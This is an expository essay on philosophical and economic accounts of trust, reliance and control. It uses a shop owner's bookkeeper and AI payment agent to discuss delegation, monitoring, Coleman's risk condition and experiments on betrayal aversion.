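# Trust, Control and Dependence: Philosophical Accounts and the Delegation of Decisions to AI Systems

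## What trust is and how it differs from reliance

Trust is the attitude of a person who counts on someone else to do something, or to look after something she values, without a guarantee that it will turn out well. People trust pilots and doctors with their safety, and they trust strangers in foreign cities to give them honest directions. They have little choice, since nobody can take care of her own health, children, reputation and livelihood alone. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier drew attention to how much of life depends on trust and how little her colleagues had written about it. Philosophers have since written a great deal about trust, and they agree on a few of its features but still disagree about how it differs from reliance.

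A shop owner uses a timer to switch off her lights at eight in the evening. She also employs a bookkeeper to pay her suppliers. He reads the invoices, works out which are due and sends the money from the shop's account. She later gives this job to an AI agent, software that can make the payments itself. In all three cases, something she cares about depends on what happens while she is away. Most philosophers would say that she can trust the bookkeeper but does not trust the timer. The AI agent is harder to classify, and the terms for classifying it come from the two easier cases.

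### Reliance and the form of trust

The shop owner, who trusts, is the trustor, and the bookkeeper is the trustee. Reliance is broader than trust and applies to things as well as people. For example, a person relies on her chair not to collapse and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Many philosophers now use Richard Holton's 1994 definition of reliance, on which relying on something means planning on it, or working "around the supposition" that it will happen. The owner relies on the timer once she locks the door without touching the light switch. She need not be sure it will work. She may remember that it stuck twice last winter and still go home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, this allowance for doubt matters because a trustor has to accept some risk, and people who relied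 only on what they believed would happen would not see themselves as running one.

Dependence differs from reliance because it requires no plan. Suppose an earlier tenant wired the shop's freezer to a second timer and told nobody. The owner's stock depends on that timer, since the food will spoil if the timer cuts the power, but she does not rely on it because none of her plans involve it.

Trust usually has three parts. Russell Hardin wrote it as "A trusts B to do X". A shop owner may trust her bookkeeper to pay her suppliers without trusting him to dress the shop window or mind her daughter. Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which names the good at stake instead of the task. In this version, the owner trusts the bookkeeper with the money in the account, and perhaps also with her standing among the suppliers, which repeated late payments would damage. The two forms fit together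 well enough, since these are the things she could lose if he does the job badly.

*An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) distinguishes two shorter forms of trust. In two-place trust, one person trusts another with no particular end in view. One-place trust is a general disposition to trust. Most philosophers treat the three-place form as basic and define the others in terms of it. Katherine Hawley took trusting a person in general to be relying on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections. Paul Faulkner argued that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton argued that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her *for* some further thing, and that trust may be like love in this respect. Both objections have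 some force for families and friends, but they matter less for the shop, because whoever hands over a job has to say, at least roughly, what the job is.

### What trust requires

Philosophers agree, or nearly agree, on three conditions for trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trustor must be vulnerable to the trustee, and must rely on the trustee to be both competent and willing to do what the trustor trusts them to do.

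Vulnerability means at least that the trustee may fail to do what the trustor depends on him to do. The bookkeeper can pay late, pay the wrong firm, or pay himself. If the owner had a guarantee against all this, she would not need to trust him. If she tries to create one by checking every transfer, at some point the checking probably replaces the trust. In Baier's narrower first approximation, the trustor accepts that another person could harm her out of ill will or a lack of good will, but does not expect that he will.

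A trusted person need only be competent in what they are trusted to do. This can include moral competence, since someone trusted to be honest has to know what honesty requires. An owner cannot trust a well-meaning bookkeeper with the account if he mistakes reminders for new invoices and so pays every bill twice.

The timer's failures can hurt the owner, and she counts on it to work, which is something like counting on competence. But it doesn't meet the condition of willingness, because a timer is neither willing nor unwilling to turn off the lights. With the bookkeeper, she relies on a motive as well as a skill, and much of the philosophical literature is a debate over whether it matters which motive he has.

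The conditions do not specify how confident a trustor must be. Dormandy describes someone dangling from a cliff who trusts her bitterest enemy to pull her up, though she thinks the enemy will probably let her fall. A sceptic could call this merely desperate reliance. Dormandy does not settle whether it is real trust, but she notes that the person on the cliff still presupposes norms about what the enemy ought to do. This distinguishes her attitude from reliance on an object such as a rope, which involves no such norms.

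### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. A trustee can betray a trustor, or at least let her down, while something she merely relies on can only disappoint her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed by it. The same is true of the shop's timer. But if the bookkeeper pays himself out of the suppliers' money, he has wronged the owner, not merely disappointed them.

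The test concerns which reaction is appropriate, and people may not react that way. In Hawley's example, a shelf gives way under a vase. The vase's owner might feel betrayed by the shelf, but she would be making a mistake. On this test, therefore, a user's strong feelings towards a device are not evidence that the user trusted it in the philosophers' sense.

We can rely on people without trusting them, much as we rely on things. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Baier also wrote, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." She imagined a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying, and they count on the new security guard to frighten off poisoners.

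Dormandy distinguishes expecting *that* someone will do something from expecting it *of* him. Philosophers call the first kind of expectation predictive and the second normative. A woman who has worked late may expect that her partner will wash the dishes because he usually does on such nights, even though it is her turn. On another night, when it is his turn, she expects it of him, even though he often forgets and she does not expect that he will do it. Kant's neighbours had only predictive expectations about him. The shop owner has only predictive expectations about her timer, but she normally has both kinds about her bookkeeper.

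The test requires only that betrayal be possible, since a trustee can also fail by accident. A bookkeeper who misses a payment because he is in hospital has betrayed nobody. What philosophers call therapeutic trust is harder to classify. Parents might leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting her to wreck the living room, in the hope that being trusted will make her more responsible over time. If she wrecks it, they may well feel disappointed but not betrayed. Perhaps this is an unusual sort of trust, or perhaps Baier's test is slightly too strict. In either case, the test still applies to ordinary trust.

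A more serious limitation is that the test sorts cases without explaining why the bookkeeper can betray the owner and the timer cannot. Most philosophers answer that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Hawley's phrase, but they disagree about what the factor is. Candidates include the trustee's good will, a commitment on his part, his responsiveness to being counted on, and the trustor's readiness to hold him responsible.

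Some writers deny that trust involves any extra factor beyond reliance. On this view, which Dormandy finds most often in the social sciences, trusting someone just means planning around her predicted behaviour. The bookkeeper then differs from the timer only in how easy he is to predict. This gives a usable notion of confidence, but it cannot explain why Kant's neighbours, who predicted him very well, would have had no grounds to reproach him if he had broken his routine.

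Other critics keep the rich notion of trust but deny that it requires reliance. Kelsall rejects the common view that trust involves a special form of reliance and develops an account without it. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a good puzzle that also counts against the common view: people rely on others for practical reasons, but practical reasons do not seem to produce trust. If the shop owner is offered a thousand pounds to leave the invoices with a man she suspects of theft, she may well leave them, but the money will not make her trust him. Not everyone accepts that practical reasons cannot produce trust. Holton thought that a person can decide to trust, and in therapeutic trust, parents seem to do so for a practical reason.

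A third group doubts that "trust" names a single thing. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, agrees with Baier that trust is distinct from reliance, but he argues that speakers stretch the word to new uses and that it is a mistake to look for a single attitude of trust. Everyday speech gives his view some support, since people do talk of trusting a shelf or a piece of software. Faulkner calls reliance together with a belief that things will go as hoped "predictive trust", and uses "affective trust" for the kind that involves normative expectations and that a trustee can betray. Philosophers mostly reserve the word "trust" for the second and call the first reliance. Under that usage, at least, the fact that people speak loosely of trusting software does not settle whether the owner can trust hers.

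### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other. An employer may turn away an honest bookkeeper because he reminds her of a dishonest one, or she may trust and hire a thief who has excellent references. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her trust in the thief is justified, because she has good evidence for it, but not well-grounded, because he is not trustworthy. She may also neither trust nor distrust an applicant about whom she has formed no view, since distrust is more than the absence of trust.

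A trustworthy person is at least competent and willing. Philosophers disagree about whether he must also be willing for the right reasons, which is part of the dispute over what trust requires beyond reliance. Suppose the bookkeeper pays every bill on time purely because he fears the penalties for doing his job badly. He is reliable, and Margaret Urban Walker would allow that he may also be trustworthy, since she thinks a trustworthy person can be motivated by fear of penalties. Baier would say that the owner does not yet trust him, because she considers counting on someone's fear to be mere reliance.

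### Delegating to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions rather than only giving answers, and it is now usually built around a large language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes it as a loop in which the system perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, repeating until it reaches a goal or uses up a budget. A chatbot could tell the shop owner which invoices look overdue, and she would then pay them. Her agent opens the invoices, checks them against the bank balance, sends the transfers, finds that one has bounced and tries again.

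How much the owner still has to do varies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, presents autonomy as a spectrum of user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The owner is an approver if the agent waits for her to confirm each transfer, and an observer if she only watches it pay.

Philosophers and engineers use the word "agent" differently. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". By this she meant things with wills, and she was willing to stretch the idea of a will to cover firms and government bodies. An engineer who calls a program an agent is describing the loop, not claiming that the program has a will.

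Delegating a task means giving another person or system the authority to carry it out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, observe that users also hand over considerable discretion, because they give instructions in loose, everyday language. An agent told to "pay the suppliers" must decide which invoices count, which to pay first when money is short, what to do about a disputed bill and how to report what it did. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue that delegation also involves assigning responsibility, and so affects who is accountable for the outcome. They usually reserve the term for tasks too complex for a simple subroutine. In that sense, the owner delegates to the bookkeeper and the AI agent but not to the timer, which makes no decisions.

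Tomašev and colleagues also grade tasks by how reversible they are. They want stricter safeguards for tasks that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a financial trade, than for tasks like drafting an email, which a person can throw away. The shop's payments probably belong with the irreversible tasks, because the owner may not get back money that a bookkeeper or an AI agent sends to the wrong account.

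## Trusting as giving up control

The shop owner may not be able to reverse a payment, so she has a good reason to check each one before it goes out. But if she checks them all, the bookkeeper saves her little work, and her checking may take the place of trust. Cases like this lead many writers to think that trust begins where control ends. Someone has control over a task if she can find out how it is going and change its course in time. The milder version of this view is that people need trust only where they lack control. The stronger version is that trust and control exclude each other, so an owner who keeps control of the payments does not trust the bookkeeper who makes them.

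### Acting before one can check

*Trust as a Commodity* (1988), by the economist Partha Dasgupta, defines trust as correct expectations about what other people will do, in situations where someone must choose her own action before she can monitor theirs. For example, a business owner gives her bookkeeper access to an account on the first of the month but can't see what he did with it until the bank statement arrives on the thirtieth. If she could watch each payment and recall it, she would not need to rely on expectations. The word "correct" is odd, because it implies that an owner who wrongly expects her bookkeeper to be honest does not trust him. Without that word, the definition fits many ordinary cases, though it leaves open whether the owner stops trusting her bookkeeper once the bank starts alerting her to every payment.

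*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a standard work in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something important to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By this definition, the owner can keep receiving the alerts and still trust her bookkeeper, provided that her willingness to leave him in charge does not depend on them. She can test this by imagining that the alerts stop. If she would take the account back the same day, she was relying on the alerts more than on him. The paper also distinguishes being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, so an owner can trust an applicant whom she never hires.

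People usually combine trust with checking. In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) give the example of a client who wants a harbour dredged. The client can rely on the dredging company to choose safe methods and obey the law, or can work out the risks, choose the methods, investigate the company's history and monitor each stage of the work. The more of this work the client does, the less the client depends on the company's judgement. Nickel and Vaesen conclude that actively controlling risks tends to reduce trust.

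They add that the client may need to trust the company less, which is different from trusting it less. If a new law required the owner to inspect every payment, she would no longer need to trust her bookkeeper much, but she might well trust him as much as before.

### Leaving someone discretion

The client who leaves the methods to the company gives up a say in how the company does the work. Baier put this at the centre of her account of trust. She argued that someone trusted with a valued thing has some discretion in looking after it, meaning the freedom to decide how to act within the limits of the job. A reader of her paper objected that a child who goes to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that the child may find the mailbox sealed, as on Inauguration Day in Washington, and then his parent trusts him to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. Such unforeseen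 problems are common in bookkeeping. Even an owner who hands over a plain list of bills leaves the bookkeeper to decide what to do when two of them have the same invoice number.

Discretion has limits, which the trustor seldom spells out. In Baier's view, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. The bookkeeper would make the same mistake if he moved the shop's savings into an account with a better interest rate. The owner trusted him only with the bills, and she expects him to know this without a written rule.

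Discretion also makes bad work easier to hide, since a plumber or surgeon can often pass off a poor or even deliberately harmful job as an honest choice that turned out badly. Baier therefore thought that the special danger in trust is harm that the trustor has not yet noticed. Suppose the bookkeeper delays paying one supplier as a favour to a rival firm. He can tell the owner that he was keeping cash for wages, which might even be a sensible policy. She is counting on him to use his discretion well and to be truthful about how he used it. The more discretion he has, the harder it is for either of them to tell whether he has failed her, which is why Baier thought that lasting trust takes some tact and willingness to forgive.

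An owner who leaves her bookkeeper any discretion has to trust him to some extent, even if she also threatens him with penalties. Penalties deter the failures she can detect, and discretion makes failures hard to detect. Baier considered an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife. He can go on trusting her while knowing that she would lose a great deal by failing him, as long as he believes she also has some good will. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, he would be sensible to cut her discretion to almost nothing, because she could use whatever is left to work against him. A sensible owner who came to think this of her bookkeeper would choose the bills, amounts and dates herself and have him only press the button.

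### Where control goes after delegation

Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi worked out in more detail what control a trustor can keep. Considering software agents as well as people, they argued in *Trust and control* (2000) that a good theory of trust needs a theory of control.

Control in their model has two parts, feedback and intervention. Feedback is information about how the payments are going. The owner can get it by watching the bookkeeper, reading his reports, or seeing results such as a receipt from a supplier. Intervention changes what happens next. She needs both, because the power to freeze the account is of little use if she never learns that something is wrong. The feedback also has to arrive while she can still act on it. A bank statement that comes three weeks late may list payments she can no longer stop.

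When the owner delegates the payments, she also has to decide who, if anyone, controls them. She can keep control and read each batch before it goes out. She can give it to a third person, such as an accountant who goes through the payments every Friday. She can give it to the bookkeeper, who then compares his own payments with the bank's records and corrects his mistakes. Or she can drop it, so that nobody checks the payments. The last two cases may look the same to her, since she does nothing in either. But if she has asked the bookkeeper to check his own work, she has given him a second job and is trusting him to do that one as well.

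Falcone and Castelfranchi list five kinds of intervention. In the shop, they would look like this:

- Stopping the task: the owner tells the bookkeeper to send nothing more this week.
- Substitution: she takes over part of the job and pays the disputed bill herself.
- Correcting the delegation: she changes the task, so that he now chases the shop's debtors before he pays anyone.
- Specifying or loosening it: she tells him to pay the oldest bills first, or she drops that rule and leaves the order to him.
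- Repairing it: she leaves his task as it is but adds a step, such as moving money from the savings account so that his payments will clear.

These interventions affect the bookkeeper's discretion differently. Stopping the task ends his discretion, and a rule about the oldest bills narrows it. Moving money from the savings leaves it unchanged, and dropping a rule gives him more. So an owner can use her control without taking any decision away from him, which means that control is not quite a fixed quantity that one of them has only if the other lacks it.

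### Strict and broad trust

*Trust and control* argues that whether trust and control exclude each other depends on what one means by trust. Strict trust is trust in the trustee's competence and willingness when he acts on his own. Broad trust is the confidence the trustor needs to rely on him for the job, and it can also rest on other things, such as guarantees and an accountant's Friday visits. Falcone and Castelfranchi make three claims about how control affects each kind of trust.

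They claim that control excludes strict trust. To the extent that the owner counts on the accountant to catch a bad payment, she is not counting on the bookkeeper to avoid it.

They also claim that control completes broad trust. Suppose the owner thinks the bookkeeper would get 90 payments in 100 right, but she will not hand over the account unless she can expect at least 97. An accountant who catches four mistakes in every five would correct eight of the remaining ten, bringing the total to 98, so she can hand it over. Without the accountant, she would have kept the job herself, so control leads to more delegation. Her opinion of the bookkeeper has not changed. She still trusts him strictly for the 90, which suggests that the exclusion claim is too strong if it means that any control removes all strict trust. It is more plausible that control adds to strict trust when strict trust alone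 is not enough.

They also claim that control can make the trustee more or less trustworthy. The bookkeeper may take more care because he knows that someone will check his work. He may also take offence, or grow careless because the accountant will catch his mistakes. Experiments have found effects in both directions. In the example, the owner would be worse off with the accountant only if the bookkeeper got fewer than 50 payments right. At 50, the accountant would correct 40 of the other 50, for a total of 90, which is what the owner expected from the bookkeeper alone. This assumes that the accountant catches the same share of mistakes when there are 50 as when there are ten, which is doubtful.

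*Trust and control* concludes, paradoxically, that control can even increase strict trust, because it can make the trustee more willing or more able. This seems right for competence. If the accountant's corrections teach the bookkeeper to spot duplicate invoices, he keeps the skill after her visits stop. The claim is less clear for willingness. A bookkeeper who is diligent only on the days before a visit has not himself become more willing, and Baier would say that the owner is relying on the bookkeeper's fear of the accountant.

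Some kinds of control threaten trust more than others. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish control that influences the trustee not to break rules or make mistakes from control that prevents damage when he does. Telling the bookkeeper about the Friday visits is meant to influence him, since the visits can't affect his conduct unless he knows about them. A delay at the bank that gives the owner a day to recall any payment limits the damage whether or not the bookkeeper knows about it.

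Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction when discussing how much monitoring is compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work, but then secretly follows the car the whole way. By following the car, she seems to stop trusting the driver. But parents who lend their car to a teenager and buy extra insurance can still trust the teenager to drive it. The encyclopedia suggests that following the car guards against betrayal itself, whereas insurance limits the harm a betrayal would do. Nickel and Vaesen seem to disagree, since they count insurance among the steps that reduce a client's trust in the dredging company. Both may be right, because insurance leaves the client with less at stake, and so less to trust the company with, but it still leaves the decisions to the company and implies no suspicion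 about how it will make them.

### Trusting the controller

An owner who doubts her bookkeeper and hires an accountant to watch him now depends on the accountant, who may be lazy or an old friend of the bookkeeper's. According to *Trust and control*, control calls for new forms of trust in the control itself or whoever exercises it, in the trustee as someone under control, and in any authorities who stand behind it. The owner must trust the bookkeeper to hand over complete records, because the accountant can't check a payment that she never sees. A penalty clause in the bookkeeper's contract protects the owner little unless the courts will enforce it. The owner could hire a second accountant to watch the first, but she would eventually have to trust someone whom nobody checks.

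She can't avoid trust by checking everything herself, because she would still have to trust the bank's records and the suppliers' invoices. The most she can do is choose whom and what to trust, but that is still worth doing. If the bookkeeper and the accountant are strangers, money disappears only when both fail, so she is safer than if she relied on one man's honesty. If they are friends, the second person adds little safety.

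### A reason against taking precautions

Falcone and Castelfranchi describe where control can go, but an owner may leave a bookkeeper unchecked for many reasons, including laziness. According to Arnon Keren's *Trust and Belief* (2014), whether she trusts him depends on her reason. Keren borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a preemptive reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an officer's order gives a soldier a reason to march and a reason not to act on his own view of whether marching is wise. Keren argues that when we trust someone, we see ourselves as having a preemptive reason against taking precautions in case he fails us.

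In Keren's main example, a shop owner goes out on an errand and leaves an employee alone with a lot of money in the till. If she switches on the security camera to keep an eye on him, she does not really trust him, even if she believes that he is honest and the camera is only a precaution. If she is so nervous about leaving a new employee alone that she forgets the camera, she does not trust him either, because she thought she had every reason to take a precaution. If she switches the camera on to make a film for training future staff, the employee cannot complain of a lack of trust. So whether the camera is on does not settle whether she trusts him. Similarly, an owner who reads through the payments to learn how the accounts work is not checking up on her bookkeeper.

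The reason also has to come from what the trustor believes about the trustee. Keren imagines an army captain who orders a sergeant to act as if he trusted a certain private. The sergeant obeys and takes no precautions, but he may not trust the private at all. If the shop had a second owner who insisted on an end to the Friday visits, the first owner might agree for the sake of peace without changing her view of the bookkeeper. Keren concludes that a person trusts someone to do something only if she believes him trustworthy, sees this as a reason to rely on him without precautions, and responds to that reason. All this comes in degrees, so an owner who glances at the monthly statement can still trust her bookkeeper a good deal.

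One argument for this account concerns two doctors diagnosing the same patient. Each can examine the patient and then use the other's opinion as further evidence. But they cannot knowingly each take the other's word for the diagnosis, because then neither opinion would rest on any evidence. Keren thinks this is hard to explain unless taking someone's word involves setting aside one's own evidence. The same problem can arise in the shop. If the owner signs off a batch of payments because she assumes the bookkeeper has checked it, and he sends it because she has signed it, nobody has looked at the invoices.

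Keren also counts paying attention to bad signs as a precaution, which has the uncomfortable consequence that trusting someone can mean ignoring such signs. He describes a parent at a show who has heard that her little boy was crying, but dismisses the thought because she and her partner can trust the babysitter. People who trust do behave like this, but it does not follow that they should. In *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, Jäger rejects a related inference about experts, that because trusting an expert means making oneself vulnerable to her, one must stop using one's own reasons, even as a backup. His point seems to carry over to the bookkeeper. The owner's trust gives her a reason not to go looking for evidence against the bookkeeper, but if an angry supplier rings to say he has not been paid since March, she can take the call seriously and still have trusted the bookkeeper until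 then.

### Is trust an exchange?

Trust is sometimes an exchange, in which the trustor gives up some control and gets someone else's help in return. The shop fits this description fairly well, since the owner had control of the payments, chose to hand them over, and gets her evenings back. But an exchange requires something to give, a choice to give it, and some understanding of what comes back, and trust can exist without any of these.

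Infants have no control to give up, because they have never been able to look after anything they care about without their parents' help. Baier thought that infants must nevertheless be born with some readiness to trust, because otherwise they would refuse food, and because it would be something of a miracle if people who began with complete distrust ever came to trust anyone. She also argued that parents do not owe care as part of an exchange, since parents who knew that they or the child would die within ten years, before the child could look after them in turn, would owe it the same care until then. Infants are also a problem for Keren, since it is hard to credit a newborn with a belief that its mother is trustworthy, let alone with a reason against taking precautions. His account probably fits adults who could have checked but didn't.

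Many adults never chose their dependence either. Baier pointed out that for most of history, women did not freely choose their relationships with husbands, children and fellow workers, and servants and slaves did not choose theirs. They found themselves among people they could trust or distrust, and often had little to bargain with.

One could reply that this is not trust. Nickel and Vaesen hold that someone who relies on another only because of coercion, or for lack of an alternative, does not trust. This seems right, but the word "only" matters. If the owner bought the shop with the bookkeeper already in it, and nobody else understands the accounts, she can't check his work or replace him. She may watch him resentfully and wish she could do both, or she may come to think well of him and stop wishing it. She is equally dependent and has no control in either case, but she trusts him only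 in the second. Keren's account helps explain the difference, because it allows that someone with no opportunity to take precautions can trust if she would be willing to forgo them when she had the chance.

The remaining part of the idea, that the trustor knows what she will get back, comes from contracts. Baier argued that moral philosophers had paid too much attention to contracts and too little to other forms of trust. A contract sets out what each side must do and what happens if they don't, so it allows wary strangers to cooperate at little risk. For that reason she called trust between the parties to a contract a "limit case". Most of what we trust people to do is too indefinite for a contract to list. In her example, she trusts a plumber who comes to clear her drains to do whatever is necessary and safe. If he planted explosives in her basement because of some grudge, she would hardly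 sue him for breach of contract, and she would never have thought to ask him to promise not to do so.

Even contracts and promises require some trust in the other person's judgement. Baier describes someone who promised to help her move house and arrives saying he had to leave his suddenly ill mother to look after herself, because he could not break a promise. She would accept no more promises from him. A bookkeeper who kept strictly to his contract could fail the owner in the same way, for instance by paying a large bill on the agreed date to a supplier who had gone bankrupt that morning.

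A defender of the control view can accept all of this and drop the word "exchange". Trusting then requires accepting someone else's discretion over a thing one cares about, whether or not one ever had control of it, could take it back, or expects anything in return. This reply fits Baier's remark that people who gain by trusting need not trust for the sake of that gain. It covers the owner who hires a bookkeeper, the owner who inherits one, and perhaps the infant, if letting itself be fed counts as acceptance.

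The word "accept" must have a rather weak sense to cover so much, and at its weakest it also applies to people who have merely given up. A prisoner who no longer resists his guards has in some sense accepted their discretion over him, but he may expect the worst of them. Baier's definition of trust excludes him because he is not confident that they will not harm him. Suppose the owner who inherited her bookkeeper has stopped wishing that she could check his work. She has the confidence Baier requires if she stopped because she thinks well of him, but not if she stopped only because wishing was no use.

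## When giving up control is worth the risk

An owner can be more or less confident in her bookkeeper, and even if she is fairly confident, she still has to decide whether to hand over the account. Many economists and sociologists treat this decision as a bet on his conduct. She gains if he does the job well and loses if he doesn't, so she should hand over the account only if he is likely enough to do it well, given how much she could gain or lose.

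### Coleman's condition

The sociologist James Coleman worked out how good the odds must be for trust to be worth the risk in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, and returned to relations of trust in a chapter of *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). In one of the essay's examples, a Norwegian shipowner rang Hambros, a merchant bank in London, on a Friday afternoon to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship until it received £200,000. A Hambros manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or a signature. The bank would gain if the shipowner was honest and solvent, and lose if he was not.

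Coleman thought that a person deciding whether to trust needs three quantities. These are the probability p that the trustee will prove trustworthy, the gain G if he does, and the loss L if he doesn't, with both amounts measured against not trusting him at all. The bet is favourable on average when

pG > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's own version:

p/(1 − p) > L/G

So the odds that the trustee is trustworthy must be better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

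Suppose a month of good bookkeeping is worth £100 more to the owner, after wages, than doing the payments herself. A bad month costs her £900, because money goes to the wrong account and never comes back. L/G is 9, so she needs odds better than nine to one, and p must exceed 0.9. If she puts p at 0.85, her expected result is £85 − £135, a loss of £50 a month. She should keep doing the payments herself, even though she thinks he would very probably do them well.

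Coleman's condition applies to someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. An owner who could not pay her staff after losing £900 should want better odds than nine to one. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add that some losses are so bad that a person may refuse the bet, however unlikely the loss or large the prize. Their model therefore includes a limit on acceptable damage.

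Trustors seldom know all three quantities equally well. The Hambros manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose, but he could only guess at the future business it might gain, and the main unknown was whether the shipowner would repay. Coleman thought this explained why trustors look for information. They want to move their estimate of p well away from the point where the decision could go either way. For the owner, that point is 0.9. A phone call to the bookkeeper's last employer might change her decision if her estimate starts at 0.85, but probably not if it starts at 0.4.

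Other people can help in two ways. The last employer would be an advisor in Coleman's terms, someone who affects the trustor's estimate of p and risks only a reputation for good judgement. A guarantor takes on some of the loss, as Hambros did when it guaranteed the £200,000 that the Amsterdam bank paid out. If an insurer agreed to cover £600 of the owner's £900 for a negligible premium, L would fall to 300 and p would have to exceed only 0.75, so she could hand over the account without learning anything new about the bookkeeper.

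### What checking is worth

Checking also lowers the expected loss, but it costs something. Suppose an accountant charges £10 a month and catches 80% of failures before they do any harm, and the owner neither gains nor loses from a failure she catches. At p = 0.85, her checks cut the expected loss from failures from £135 a month to a fifth of that, £27. The owner can then expect 85 − 27 − 10, or £48 a month, instead of a loss of £50.

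More generally, if checking costs m and catches a share c of failures, delegating with checks is worthwhile when

pG − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − m > 0

With the accountant, this holds for any p above about 0.68. The owner's opinion of the bookkeeper is the same as before, so in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms her broad trust has grown and her strict trust has not. The benefit shrinks as checking gets dearer or catches less:

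| Monthly cost of checking | Failures caught | Expected result at p = 0.85 | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | None | −£50 | 0.90 |
| £10 | 80% | £48 | 0.68 |
| £50 | 80% | £8 | 0.82 |
| £72 | 80% | −£14 | 0.90 |
| £10 | 40% | −£6 | 0.86 |
| £10 | None | −£60 | 0.91 |

At £72 a month, even this good accountant does not make it worthwhile to delegate to any bookkeeper the owner would have rejected without her. An accountant who catches nothing leaves the owner slightly worse off, since the owner pays her fee and gets no protection. Nobody may notice that she is missing mistakes, because she would also report none if the books were correct.

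Checking saves (1 − p)cL on average, so it is worth less when the trustee is more reliable. At p = 0.85, the accountant saves the owner £108 a month. At p = 0.99, she saves only £7.20, which is less than her fee, so the owner should stop paying her. Keren would probably say that this owner still does not fully trust the bookkeeper, because the owner would rehire the accountant if the fee fell to £5.

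An owner who counts only the accountant's £10 fee will also tend to check too much, because too little trust has other disadvantages. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that people with too little confidence pass over good partners, wait for more evidence than they need, and spend time on checks that cause friction. Such people may also specify the task so tightly that the trustee can't use his own knowledge. Simpson makes a similar point about "guard labour", the work of watching people and enforcing compliance, which produces nothing itself. He calls trust an "agency multiplier" because people can get much more done through others than alone, and relying on them through trust often takes fewer resources than relying on them through threats.

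### Betting on a person

In Coleman's condition, a loss of £900 counts the same whether a thief or a power cut causes it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat the two alike. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area and gave some a choice between a certain $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8. In Coleman's terms, G was 5 and L was 2, so the risky option was favourable at any p above 2/7 (about 0.29).

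In the trust game, anyone who took the risk let a stranger choose between $15 for each of them and $22 for the stranger with $8 for the person who took the risk. In a second version, a marble drawn from an urn decided the outcome, which affected only the person choosing. In a third, the draw also decided whether a second person, who had no say, got $15 or $22. This version accounted for the possibility that people care about what others earn.

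Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each person for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risk. If the true probability was at least that high, they took the risk, and otherwise they got the $10. In the trust game, the true probability was the share of strangers in the session who had chosen the even split. Since people's answers couldn't change this probability, they had no reason to overstate their minimum.

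On average, people asked for a probability of at least 0.37 when the urn affected only them, 0.32 when it also affected someone else, and 0.54 when a stranger decided. Only 29% of the strangers chose the even split, so anyone who asked for 0.54 got the safe $10. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the gap between the urn and the stranger betrayal aversion. They argue that getting $8 from someone who chose to take $22 is worse than getting $8 from an urn. For a risk-neutral person, an answer of 0.54 implies that getting $8 through betrayal feels as bad as getting about $4 by chance. If being cheated by her bookkeeper would hurt the shop owner as much as losing another £300, she should require p to be above 0.92 instead of 0.9.

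Bohnet and Zeckhauser discuss a rival explanation, that people may dislike leaving the decision to someone else even if that person then treats them well. If people disliked being in a stranger's hands as much as losing about $1.80, whatever the outcome, that would produce the same 0.54. They concede that their data can't separate the two explanations, but they favour betrayal because in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who accepted a high wage and then shirked. Those experiments show that people resent betrayal, but they are weaker evidence that expecting to resent it made people ask for better odds.

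Later results are mixed. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal aversion*, found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally wanted better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. *What you don't know won't hurt you* noted that loss aversion could have contributed to the earlier findings. It used a new design to isolate betrayal aversion and still found a substantial effect. But *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (2020) found no sign of betrayal aversion in two laboratory studies with 841 participants. When the perceived chances of winning were the same on average, participants were more willing to risk money on a stranger than on a lottery.

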